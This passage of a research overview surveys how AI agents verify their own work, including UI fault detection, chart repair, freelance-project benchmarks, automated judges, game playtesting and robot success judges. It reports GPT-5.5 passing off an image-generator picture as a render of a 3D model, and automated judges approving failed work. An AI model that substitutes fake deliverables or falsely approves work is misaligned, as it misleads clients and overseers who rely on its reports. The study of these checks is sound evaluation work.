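| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% | 62% | 0.48 |

Every frontier model missed more than half of the faults of each kind, and flagged at least 18% of the pages labeled clean. Some of those flags were correct, because the pages had real faults and were mislabeled. One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found that 85 had the wrong label. Excluding those 85 changed no model's F1 by more than 0.01, so the labeling errors explain little of the result.

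A separate test contained 367 text layout faults. Gemini 4 Argon found 47% of them, GPT-6.1 Sol 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 72%. All three found at least 86% of the words that were broken in the middle. Labels with touching letters were much harder to detect, and Argon found 17% of them, Sol 27% and Opus 73%. However, Opus also flagged 80% of the clean pages in this test.

The text test also included 71 pages on which all similar pieces of text had the same unusual spacing. The researchers counted these pages as correct because they were consistent, but the three models flagged between 56% and 96% of them. The models seem to have flagged unusual spacing whether or not it matched the rest of the page.

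Much of this looks like a perception limit. The frontier models answered nearly every general design question posed in words. When a red box marked the defect, they named it correctly in 41 to 59 of 70 cases. They did worse when they had to find a defect on an unmarked page.

More reasoning did not clearly help either. On a sample of 138 pages, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 was 0.19 at medium effort, which took 14 seconds per page, and 0.22 at maximum effort, which took 70 seconds. Two runs at the same setting sometimes differed by more than 0.03. If the model loses a detail while reading the image, it can't reason about that detail afterwards.

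Frontier models found only 5% to 19% of the icons that came from another brand's design system. Three AI judges examined 62 of these icons and decided by majority vote that 43 looked normal on the page and were wrong only by the brand's own conventions. Reading the image more closely would not reveal those faults, because the page does not show those conventions. The models also knew some brands' rules much better than others, correctly answering 91% to 99% of questions about Google's well-documented Material 3 Expressive but only 14% to 32% about Honor's MagicOS 11.

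The models missed far fewer faults on OwlEye, an older set of 600 real Android screenshots, half of which have a display problem such as a missing image or overlapping text. Argon flagged 96% of the faulty screens and Sol flagged 100%, but false alarms were common. Argon also flagged 28% of the normal screens, and Sol flagged 63%. This test is easier because the models only have to judge each screen as a whole and many of the faults are conspicuous.

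### A small model trained to check

ProofJudge is a version of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. Sun and colleagues trained it on 17,285 examples, 42% of them clean pages, and its F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.48.

ProofJudge and Argon both found about 40% of the faults, but ProofJudge scored higher because far fewer of its boxes were wrong. This was largely due to a strict cut-off, which discards a finding unless the model puts the chance that the page is clean at about 1% or less. Without the cut-off, ProofJudge flagged 25% of clean real screens and 58% of clean generated pages, although its F1 was still 0.46. Setting a good cut-off required other pages with known faults.

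The comparison also favours ProofJudge, because the same program made the faults in its training pages and in the test. On the real Android screens it caught 71% of the faulty ones, against Argon's 96%, and flagged almost as many normal screens. For an earlier version, the researchers had added 2,592 real screenshots, all labelled clean, to the training data. That version flagged none of the faulty Android screens, apparently because it had learned to treat all real screenshots as clean.

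A second experiment tested whether a model's findings help an agent repair the page. The researchers gave GPT-6.1 Sol the screenshots and code for 85 pages with one style fault each and 40 clean pages.

| Information about the fault | Faults fixed | Clean pages altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 12% |
| The true fault | 95% | 0% |
| Argon's findings | 55% | 15% |
| ProofJudge's findings | 25% | 0% |

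Argon's findings made the repairs worse. The agent was told to fix only the reported problems, so when a report named the wrong element, the agent didn't fix the real fault. ProofJudge's findings didn't harm clean pages, but it missed most of these faults, so the agent left them in place.

The first row is the most surprising. From screenshots alone, Sol had found only 40% to 54% of comparable faults in colour, surface and corner shape. When it also had the code, it repaired 95% without a hint. The code may have made the faults easier to find, since a planted fault is a stray rule in the page's style sheet, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot. Still, an agent that has both the code and the image should check both, because the code can be better evidence of an inconsistent style and the image is better evidence of a badly wrapped line.

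### Repairing charts and leaving good ones alone

*VisAudit* (Liu, Kahirov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the full cycle of diagnosing, repairing and re-inspecting charts. The agents received a chart, the code that drew it, the source data and a written summary of what the chart should show. They could edit the code and view the new chart any number of times.

The benchmark has 1,900 flawed charts, each with one to three planted flaws such as a wrong title, a missing legend or a value that contradicts the data. It uses them in three tracks. In Track A, the instructions describe the flaws. In Track B, the agent has to find them itself. Track C adds 300 correct charts, and the agent has to decide whether a chart needs any change.

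| Model | Flaw described, fully repaired | Flaw not described, fully repaired | Correct charts left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 47% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63% | 46% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 40% | 34% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 57% | 37% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 31% | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 60% | 28% | 72% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 35% | 25% | 33% |

The best model, Gemini, restored everything the flaws had changed on 47.4% of the charts when it had to find the flaws itself. Damage to the rest of the chart was scored separately, and Gemini caused none on 79% of the charts. The share it both fully repaired and left otherwise undamaged may be below 47.4%.

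Much of the difficulty was in finding the flaw. Describing it to the models raised Gemini's repair rate by 21 percentage points and Claude Haiku's by 32. Missing items were especially easy to overlook. When a chart's only flaw was a missing legend, Qwen repaired 75% of cases with a description and 15% without one. For wrong titles, removing the description lowered its rate only from 100% to 93%.

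The models left unchanged between 33% and 72% of the correct charts. Some of their edits were harmless. Qwen edited 28% of the correct charts but changed properties the benchmark measures in only 12%.

Further rounds of looking and editing brought little improvement. Gemma repaired 39% of the charts when limited to ten steps and 40% with no limit, but the share of charts on which it left everything else intact fell from 57% to 50%.

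These results are weaker evidence about visual checking than they seem. Most of the planted flaws contradict the summary or the data, so an agent can find many of them by comparing the chart with text. Without the summary, Gemma's repair rate dropped from 40% to 13%. The scoring program also compares properties such as titles and plotted values, so a chart with overlapping labels could still count as fully repaired. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

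### Do people see these faults at a glance?

Sun and colleagues write that designers "see these at a glance", but did not test any designers and leave such a study for future work. Liu and colleagues contrast agents with human reviewers, but did not measure how well human reviewers perform. People inspected 150 of the flawed charts in that study, but only to confirm that the flaws were real and repairable.

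To test their automatic judge, Wang and colleagues asked three people to pass or fail 200 of the rebuilt slides. The automatic judge agreed with the majority on 87% of the slides. All three people agreed on 82%, so even careful human verdicts on a picture differ fairly often.

Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring how well people judge slides at a glance. One researcher first labelled the defective slides using outlines around everything that had changed, and a second person reviewed the labels. Two volunteers then judged 88 defective slides and 30 clean ones in mixed order. They saw only the slides before and after the edit and were told to spend 20 to 30 seconds on each.

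One volunteer confirmed 50 of the 88 defects (57%) and the other confirmed 66 (75%). GPT-6 Luna flagged 69 (78%), slightly more than the better volunteer. Many of the defects the volunteers did not confirm were in page numbers, footers and web addresses, where they are easy to overlook and some people may not mind them.

One volunteer flagged only one of the 30 clean slides, and the other flagged two. In the phone-screen test, GPT-6 Luna flagged about half of the clean pages. This suggests that a person's main advantage in a visual check may be recognizing when nothing is wrong. The evidence is weak, though, because the phone-screen test differed in several ways, including the lack of a "before" picture, and two volunteers and 30 clean slides are a small sample. Neither study measured how well a professional designer would do.

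### What a look costs

Checking 1,000 pages costs $4.42 with Gemini 4 Argon and about $0.04 with ProofJudge, run on a graphics processor rented at $2 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues put 109 minutes of expert review at $86, or about $47 an hour. At that rate, a ten-second look at a page costs 13 cents, or $131 per 1,000 pages, which is about 30 times Argon's price and over 3,000 times ProofJudge's. At the volunteers' pace of 20 to 30 seconds, a look would cost 26 to 39 cents.

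The price of the look is only part of the cost of a reliable verdict. Suppose a company has 1,000 screens, 200 of them faulty, and a person spends ten seconds on every screen that the model flags. If the models did as well as they did on the real Android screens, the result would be:

| First check | Model's price | Screens a person looks at | Person's time | Total | Faulty screens the model passes |
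|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1,000 | $131 | $131 | – |
| Argon | $4.42 | 416 | $55 | $59 | 8 |
| ProofJudge | $0.04 | 342 | $45 | $45 | 58 |

Either model cuts the cost by more than half, but most of the remaining cost is still the person's time. More than half of the screens the person looks at are false alarms. ProofJudge costs $14 less than Argon but lets 50 more faulty screens through, so Argon is the better choice if a missed fault costs more than about 28 cents. The table leaves out faults the person would miss, because nobody has measured how well people check these screens.

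False alarms matter even more when faults are rare. Kim and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model to spot defects in edited slides, which raised its accuracy on new examples from 60% to 93%. More than half of the examples in their data set were defective, but in their agent's actual work, only 3.7% of the changed slides had a new defect. If the trained model was wrong equally often on good and bad slides, it would flag about 100 of every 1,000 changed slides, and about 65 of those would be fine. It would catch about 34 of the 37 defective slides, and a person would have to check about 100 slides instead of 1,000.

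## Checking by use: 3D models, video, audio and games

One picture of a slide is enough to show that a heading covers a photo, but other faults appear only when somebody uses the work. A 3D model of a chair can look solid from the front and have no back. A voice-over can be clear but run half a second behind the video. A jump button can work every time but respond too late for the player to clear the gap.

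A person drags the chair round with a mouse, watches the video or presses the button. Sight, sound and timing arrive together, and the person can follow up anything odd at once. An agent usually gets this evidence in pieces, one tool call at a time, so it relies on substitutes:

| Substitute | What the agent does | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Running the professional program | Opens the file, clicks, takes a screenshot, clicks again | Movement between screenshots, and anything behind a tool it can't operate |
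| Fixed views | Makes pictures of a 3D model from a few angles | Hidden sides, the inside, parts that don't quite join |
| Sampled frames | Takes still images from a video or a game | Sound, smoothness, and whatever happens between the images |
| Sound as text or numbers | Transcribes the speech, measures length and loudness | Whether a voice sounds natural or the music suits the scene |
| Internal state | Reads positions, scores and timers from the running program | Whether a player can see, hear or feel any of it |

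If an agent samples one frame of a video every T seconds, it has a d/T chance of capturing a glitch that lasts d seconds, as long as d is shorter than T. At one frame a second, it has a 25% chance of capturing a quarter-second flicker. Four frames a second would always capture the flicker, but a one-minute advert then takes 240 images instead of 60, and the agent still couldn't tell from them that the sound is late.

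Internal state is sometimes better evidence than a person's impression. An agent can confirm that a sword blow removed exactly 20 health points, which a player could only guess. But the agent can't tell from that number whether the blow made a sound or the enemy flinched.

### Freelance projects as a test

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in 3D design, architecture, video, audio, games, data analysis and other fields. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers, bought samples of their past work and added some projects from elsewhere. Each project has a brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

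An agent receives the brief and the files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. Each decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned job. They give it a 1 if the client would not, a 2 if it is as good as the professional's, and a 3 if it is better. The majority verdict counts. The automation rate is the share of projects with a 2 or a 3. The researchers had first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

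A verdict takes 11.4 minutes on average, about a sixtieth of the median time the work itself took. The judges also have help that a client would lack. They can compare the agent's work with a professional version, and part of the human advantage comes from a web viewer that displays dozens of file formats, so they don't need to know the program that made each file. The researchers left out projects whose files the viewer could not display.

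The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their reliability because nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. Comparisons between two agents are better evidence. In these, a judge could prefer either agent or call a tie. The judges agreed on 57% of the comparisons, against 33% by chance, and picked opposite winners in only 6%.

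In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Across about 400 evaluations, 46% of the deliverables were poor, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house whose appearance changed between views. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that could not verify their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development.

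Agents could have caught some of these faults without seeing or hearing their output, though. One delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, which it could have noticed by checking the file's duration. Some of the few successes were in audio, such as separating a singer from the accompaniment or making sound effects for a retro game. Agents can evidently do good audio work without an easy way to listen to it, perhaps because reliable audio tools do most of it.

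### From 2.5% to about 16%

By July 2026, the best score had risen to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. These figures come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs the index with the data company Scale AI.

Other reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, which was the first published figure. The judges had evaluated only 218 of the index's 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A rate of 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes out of 218, and it would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects. The current 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so the judges have probably evaluated the rest since.

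Fable 5 also ranks first on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, at 15.8%. No later scores seem to have appeared, so it is unknown how GPT-6 Astra and other newer models would do.

Better models may not account for the whole rise, because the agents also got more help. In 2025, each could spend up to $30 on a project. In 2026, the limit was $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. Agents had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when the work needed one, and a desktop with over 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D and Audacity for sound.

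Agents were no less likely to succeed at tasks that took people longer. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as examples of work that a skilled person can do quickly but agents still cannot do. Yet agents finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Transcription and playtesting are hard for agents because they depend on hearing and timing.

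### The bathroom that was only a picture

One client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and supplied a scanned plan, site photos and measurements. A designer normally does this by building a 3D model of the room, from which software calculates the pictures (rendering). A render is therefore evidence about the model, because a sink missing from the model will also be missing from the picture.

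GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model it delivered was a set of misshapen, untextured blocks. Someone who opened the model and turned it around would soon see that it did not match the picture. Unlike a badly wrapped heading, this fault would not show up in the picture, however closely someone studied it.

In another project, the client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but a closer look showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. The Center for AI Safety published three examples of Fable 5's work, including this ring, and considers none of them acceptable as finished work.

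### An automated judge that passed too much

People need about 137 hours to judge one agent on the whole index, with three verdicts per project. To save that time, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, a frontier agent that opened both the AI's work and the professional's in real programs, inspected them as a client would and decided whether the client would accept the AI's work.

The developers tuned the judge on the work of four older models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. They set a single cut-off so that the judge's overall pass rate matched the human rate of 3.3%. Then they ran the judge on the work of two models it had never assessed. The project counts in brackets are derived from the percentages.

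| Work judged | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15) | 17.9% (43) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20) | 18.8% (45) |

People accepted only 15 of GPT-5.5's projects, so at least 28 of the 43 that the judge accepted were false passes. At least 25 of the 45 it accepted from Opus 4.8 were also false passes, which means the judge's approval was wrong more than half the time for both models. The judge was still useful for comparing models, because it ranked them much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect).

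The tuning method allowed this. A cut-off chosen to match the overall pass rate gives the right number of passes, but it may still pass the wrong projects. When people reject 97% of the work, a judge can match them just by being strict, but this stops working once new models produce work that looks better.

According to the Center for AI Safety, a deeper reason is that judging these projects takes the same skills as doing them. An agent acting as judge has to open each file in the right program and use that program competently, or it won't discover flaws such as a bathroom that exists only as a picture. Agents were still weak at operating software in mid-2026. Clark reports that the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. He expects rapid improvement because the top score on the earlier, easier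 version rose from about 30% to 75% in a year.

### The critic in the loop

The agents in the July 2026 results did not work alone. To counter their overconfidence, the Center for AI Safety paired each worker with a critic. Like Anthropic's evaluator for web applications, the critic is a separate agent, and it plays the part of a demanding client:

1. The worker produces the files.
2. The critic opens them, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief.
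3. The worker revises the files in response.
4. The cycle repeats until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out.

The center reports that this improves the results and that a larger budget then leads to better work, but it has not published a comparison with and without the critic. The critic also has the same limits as the automated judge. GPT-5.5 made its bathroom using this process, so either the critic missed the substitution or the budget ran out before the worker fixed it.

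The loop may have made the automated judge look worse. A critic gets the worker to fix the faults that an agent can detect. A judge that inspects the work in much the same way as the critic will then find few faults, while people still notice the ones that agents can't detect. This could help explain why the judge overrated the new models but not the older ones, which apparently worked without a critic. Running the judge on work that the new models made without a critic would test this.

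### AI and human playtesters

Game studios have long paid people to play unfinished games and report what goes wrong. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this job. The agents see only screenshots of a browser game and act only through the mouse and keyboard.

The researchers first tested whether the agents could play the games. On 118 levels from 20 games, GPT-5.4 completed 82% within 20 attempts, compared with 92% for three human players. With ten attempts, the gap was smallest in card games (84% against 96%) and largest in platform games (64% against 87%), where the player must time each jump exactly. The researchers left shooters and other fast action games out of this test because the delay while a model computes its next move would have distorted the results.

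They then built Play2Code, in which one agent writes a game and another plays it and sends back a list of fixes, for up to five rounds. They compared it with other methods on 200 games, checking each game against a list of expected behaviours. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4.

| Method | Expected behaviours present | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| Write the game in one pass | 32% | $5 |
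| Build, run and inspect it, but don't play it (OpenGame) | 56% | $12 |
| Play2Code, rereading the code instead of playing | 59% | – |
| Play2Code | 72% | $17 |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because only the playtester changed. Playing the game exposed faults that the writer missed in its own code, such as input errors and timing problems. The difference was largest in action games and physics-heavy games.

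A separate agent, running on GPT-5.5, assigned these scores by playing each finished game. It agreed with people on 87.9% of the behaviours, and people agreed with each other on 91.4%. It did far better than the automated judge of freelance work, but its questions were easier. Every item had to describe something a tester could observe, so the lists could include whether enemies move towards the player, but not whether the difficulty feels right.

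Even so, the judge made mistakes. In one game it overlooked a small, faint control and concluded that the game could not start. In a platform game, the judge kept missing a jump and could not tell whether the game allowed too little time or it was pressing the keys too late. A person who misses a jump can usually tell by feel which it was. A manual review of 50 sessions found that the judge understood the game and played it properly in 46.

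An AI playtester's feedback depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.4's feedback focused on broken mechanics and unresponsive controls. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gave comparable attention to pacing, difficulty and the feel of the game, while nearly half of Kimi K2.5's comments were about how the game looked.

Huang and colleagues had five graduate students replace the AI playtester on 50 games. In every round, the games improved more with the students' reports than with the agent's. The agent came close in the early rounds, when a fault could be as obvious as a game not responding to a key, but in later rounds the students kept finding subtle faults in the interaction that the agent missed. The scores may understate the students' advantage, because a report that a level was boring could lead to a better game without raising its score on the lists of behaviours.

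The agent's reports were easier to trace than a human tester's because the agent logs every action and observation, while a person tends to remember the striking moments and work out the cause afterwards. If the agent reports that enemies stand still when they should patrol, a developer can check the exact screenshots and key presses. Studios could also record a human tester's screen and keyboard, so the agent has this advantage partly because they don't usually do so.

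### Judging playability from recordings

In *3D GameDev Arena* (November 2026), Bai, Jian and colleagues gave agents 108 much larger tasks, each to build a 3D browser game from an empty folder. They tested the finished games' code, had agents playtest the games, and asked people to play pairs of them without knowing which model had made which.

The agents judge playability in four steps:

1. A planner reads the specification and lists the situations a player should meet, such as entering the main scene or losing a fight.
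2. A second agent plays the game and records a short burst of images and some internal state in each situation. If it can't get there by ordinary play, it may set the game's state directly.
3. A judge looks at one situation at a time and rates it from 1 to 5, either for control (whether an action gets a clear and prompt response) or for flow (whether the player knows what is going on and what to do next).
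4. The judge abstains if the images are not enough to decide.

The average ratings for control and flow then count equally towards a score from 0 to 100, where a rating of 3 equals 50. Situations without a rating are left out of the average instead of being counted as failures. This is fairer than guessing their ratings, but it can inflate the score of a game whose worst moments are hard to record. The effect is probably small, since the agents recorded at least 91% of the planned situations for every model.

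The help in step 2 calls for more caution, because the agents used it to reach 63% of the recorded situations, and a recording of the victory screen does not prove that anyone can win. The scores hardly changed when the researchers counted only the situations reached by ordinary play, but that check covers how the situations look, not whether a player would ever reach them.

The images do contain some evidence about how a game responds. When the researchers removed the visual effects that follow a hit or another action, the control score fell and the flow score stayed the same. People's preferences were another matter:

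| Model | Code tests | 3D presentation | Playability | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 | 59 | 70 | 69 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65 | 58 | 68 | 69 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51 | 24 | 55 | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 42 | 65 | 26 |

Human preference is the percentage of comparisons a model's games would be expected to win against an average opponent. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 tied on the code tests and were five points apart on playability, but players strongly preferred Astra's games. Kimi K3 also had higher automated scores than GLM-5.3, but players ranked it lower. Bai and colleagues point out that their judge works from short, silent clips of key moments, while players experience a whole session with sound.

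They also argue that agents make better-liked games when they test the running game instead of just its code. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 spent over 60% of their debugging on type checks and isolated unit tests, which don't display the game, while the two GPT models spent most of theirs on full builds and project tests. But live browser checks made up only 8% to 11% of the GPT models' debugging, compared with 17% to 21% for the other two. The evidence linking live testing to preference is weak because it comes from four models that differ in many other ways.

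*Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Play2Evolve, a system with a stricter rule for missing evidence. Agents play a game, diagnose its faults and build a new version, and a judge compares recordings of both versions. The new version replaces the old one only if the recordings show an improvement and no serious new fault, so the old version stays if the recordings are inconclusive.

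With this system, the average score on GameCraft-Bench, an automated game benchmark, rose from 50.8 for the first versions of the games to 60.1, and people's average rating of overall quality rose from 2.38 to 3.67. Play2Code, which the researchers adapted for comparison, scored 52.5 on the benchmark, but people rated its games 2.43, barely above the first versions.

The choice of test also affected which improvements showed up. After a first round of repairs, Play2Evolve added new gameplay and better visuals, and its GameCraft-Bench score rose from 54.5 to 60.1. On GameASG-Bench, which mainly tests required functions, the share of games that passed stayed at 57.4%.

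## Checking in the physical world

An agent that builds a game can at least run it, but it can check a valve, a weld or a test tube only through a camera, an instrument, a robot or a person who is there.

### Is this valve shut?

Suppose an AI agent works for a letting agency and has booked a plumber to take away a washing machine. Before the plumber unscrews the hose, the agent has to know whether the valve behind the machine is shut. The valve's lever turns 90 degrees, and the valve should be shut when the lever lies across the pipe.

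The tenant looks behind the machine, pushes the lever until it stops and listens for water. This takes about ten seconds, and each action can catch a problem the others miss. The lever can look shut but be a few degrees short of its stop. Even when it reaches its stop, water can still get past a worn seal, and the tenant may hear a faint hiss.

The agent first needs a picture that shows how the lever lines up with the pipe. It must also know that this is the right valve, since there may be one for hot water and one for cold. After reading the lever's position, it needs evidence that the water has stopped, such as a flow meter reading or confirmation from the tenant. It then has to decide how far to trust all of this. The picture may be a week old, the meter may serve the whole building, and the tenant may have answered without looking.

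### What better perception would not fix

Suppose tenants report 1,000 valves as shut, but 50 of them still let water through (these numbers are invented). In 30 of those cases, the lever is visibly out of place. In the other 20, the lever is in the right position, but the seal is worn or the lever has come loose from the part it turns.

A model that notices 80% of the misplaced levers catches 24 of the 50 faulty valves. A model that reads every photo perfectly catches 30, but it still misses the other 20 because the photos don't show those faults. A tenant could catch most of those 20 by starting a wash and seeing whether the drum fills.

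Other physical properties raise the same problem:

| Property | Example | Why an ordinary photo falls short | What supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | A bolt is tight | A loose bolt can look the same | A wrench or a torque sensor |
| Heat | A bearing is overheating | It usually looks like a cool one | A hand held near it, or a thermal camera |
| Smell | Insulation is scorching in a cabinet | There may be no smoke yet | A nose or a gas sensor |
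| Hidden side | A pipe is rusting at the back | The camera sees only the front | A mirror or a second camera |

Instruments are sometimes better sensors than people. Nobody can smell carbon monoxide, but a cheap alarm detects it. If the right pipe has a networked flow meter, the agent can look up the flow faster than the tenant can walk to the washing machine. But fitting an instrument for every question that might come up is expensive, whereas a person can use the same eyes, ears and hands for all of them.

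### How robots decide that a task succeeded

A robot that shuts the valve itself still needs a way to tell whether it succeeded. Developers use the result of this check to decide when a robot should retry, to reward it in training, and to choose which recordings it should learn from. If the check passes a failed attempt, the robot can learn to repeat the mistake.

The easiest evidence to obtain is the robot's own record of how its joints moved. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, tested how much this record reveals, using a simulated two-armed robot that either transferred a cube or pushed a peg into a socket. Small random changes to the objects' position, angle and friction made some attempts fail. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that a simple check of the joint data had marked as successes.

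The simulator's record of where the objects ended up showed that 48% of these cube attempts and 32% of the peg attempts had failed. The rates depend on how much Bedi disturbed the objects, so they are no guide to how often working robots make this mistake. The more useful result is how many of the false passes a second check could catch:

| Evidence | Cube failures caught | Peg failures caught |
|---|---|---|
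| Joint speeds | 97% | 65% |
| Final camera image | 99% | 94% |

A failed cube transfer changes the load on the arm, which changes the joint speeds. A peg placed beside its socket affects them less. Even these figures overstate how useful the joint data would be on a real robot, because the differences were around one part in a thousand and sensor noise would hide them. The valve is similarly hard to check, since a gripper that slips off the lever can still complete its quarter turn.

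The camera check was also easy because it measured only the position and apparent size of an object with a distinctive colour. In a real kitchen or workshop, developers usually give the recording to a vision-language model, which takes images or video along with text, and ask it whether the robot did what it was told.

### How often vision-language judges are wrong

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public collections. They kept the verdict that came with each recording, which in several collections was that of the person running the robot. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy:

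**Balanced accuracy = (share of successes accepted + share of failures caught) / 2**

A judge that approves everything scores 0.5, no matter how few attempts fail. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. The judges did well when success depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a part had slotted fully into place. On one set of precise assembly tasks, no judge scored above 0.60.

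Balanced accuracy does not show how many errors were false passes. However, one collection consisted entirely of staged robot failures on 30 household tasks, so every error there was a false pass. *OSCAR* (2026), which describes a system for simulating robot videos, separately compared a model's verdicts with human labels on 100 real recordings, half of which showed failures. The table gives false passes as a share of failed attempts and false alarms as a share of successful ones.

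| Judge | Recordings | False passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge used in *OSCAR* | 50 successes, 50 failures | 10% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30 household failures | 27% | – |
| GPT-4o | 30 household failures | 47% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 household failures | 60% | – |
| RoboReward-8B | 30 household failures | 100% | – |

With only 30 recordings, the judges' ranking is uncertain. In another run with different settings, Gemini passed 43% of the failures and Gemma passed 37%. All these models are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

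The judge with the 10% false-pass rate erred towards strictness, so models are not always biased towards approval. Its approvals would still be unreliable if most attempts failed. If 500 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, it would accept 330 successes and 50 failures, so 13% of its approvals would be wrong. If only 100 succeeded, it would accept 66 successes and 90 failures, so more than half of its approvals would be wrong.

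### Typical errors and attempted remedies

Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma's reasoning on recordings it had misjudged. The reasoning often included the right doubt, but Gemma still approved the attempt. When a toy was left at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning included the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it, but left it unresolved. Gemma counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. In another recording, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera angle, and Gemma approved the attempt although two other views showed them still on the table.

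*RoboReward* (2026) gives similar examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for reasoning about the physical world. The model gave a robot full marks for opening a drawer when the drawer was still closed, and for placing a toy monkey on a towel when the robot was still holding it above the towel. It gave only two out of five for a drawer that the robot had opened.

Longer reasoning did not seem to help. Gemma's wrong answers averaged 1,868 characters of reasoning, compared with 1,464 for its right ones. A majority vote among the three best judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone, and cost about three times as much.

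Giving the judge a closer view helped a little. A model first drew a box around the part of the scene needed to answer the question, and the judge then saw only that part. Gemini's average rose from 0.773 to 0.797, because the closer view corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. On the assembly tasks, the average rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

A stricter cut-off can also reduce false passes. *VLAW* (2026) found that a small judge model passed too many failed attempts when asked for a simple yes or no. Accepting an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 80% greatly reduced the false passes on 40 hand-labelled attempts. A stricter cut-off normally rejects more good attempts as well.

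Special training works well on familiar robots but often doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. RoboReward-8B had the lowest error on its own developers' benchmark, but it judged all 30 of the household failures to be successes. All five specialised judges in *FailBench* scored lower than the general models they were trained from. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 81% on a collection in which 80% of the attempts were failures. On a set of 30 failures and 30 successes, it rejected all the failures and 28 of the successes.

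A newer judge with far more training shows the same pattern. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on about 52,600 recorded attempts. On new recordings of the same type of robot, the model's balanced accuracy was 95% and its discrimination was 0.99, where 1 is perfect. On robots and laboratories absent from its training data, its discrimination was 0.89, slightly below the 0.90 it had before this training.

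The low scores on assembly tasks may occur because the model misreads the picture or because the picture does not show whether the part is fully in place. Someone beside the robot can check by pressing the part with a finger. The judges received only images and text, although four of the collections in *FailBench* include recordings of force or sound. Giving the same judges those recordings, and asking people to judge from the video alone, would help separate the two causes.

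### When seeing the object is not enough

A model can recognise everything that matters in a scene and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) introduces 8,000 questions about real videos, covering how objects move, how a scene looks from someone else's position and what people are trying to do. The best of 27 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 57% correctly. Eleven people who each answered all the questions averaged 91%, and the lowest scored 85%.

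The comparison may favour people somewhat, because they gave their answers while the benchmark was being built, before the annotators agreed on a consensus. The models also date from around 2025. But the gap is large, and the researchers ran a control to find its cause.

The researchers paired 200 of the questions with simpler control questions, each about something the model had to see in the same frames to answer the original. For the valve, the original question might be whether a plumber had just opened or closed it, and the control might be whether the model could see the lever. Six of seven models answered between 71% and 86% of the controls correctly, 33 to 51 percentage points better than on the originals. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, did about equally badly on both, with 41% and 38%, so its main difficulty may have been seeing what was in the frames.

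Each control covers only one necessary detail, so a model could pass it and still have missed another. But an analysis of 300 errors from three models supports the same conclusion. About 12% of the errors were failures to recognise something, while 29% came from losing track of where things were over time and 24% from confusion about viewpoint. In one video, models gave the wrong final position for a golf ball relative to a particular person, a kind of mistake that a sharper picture would not correct.

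### What robots could do in November 2026

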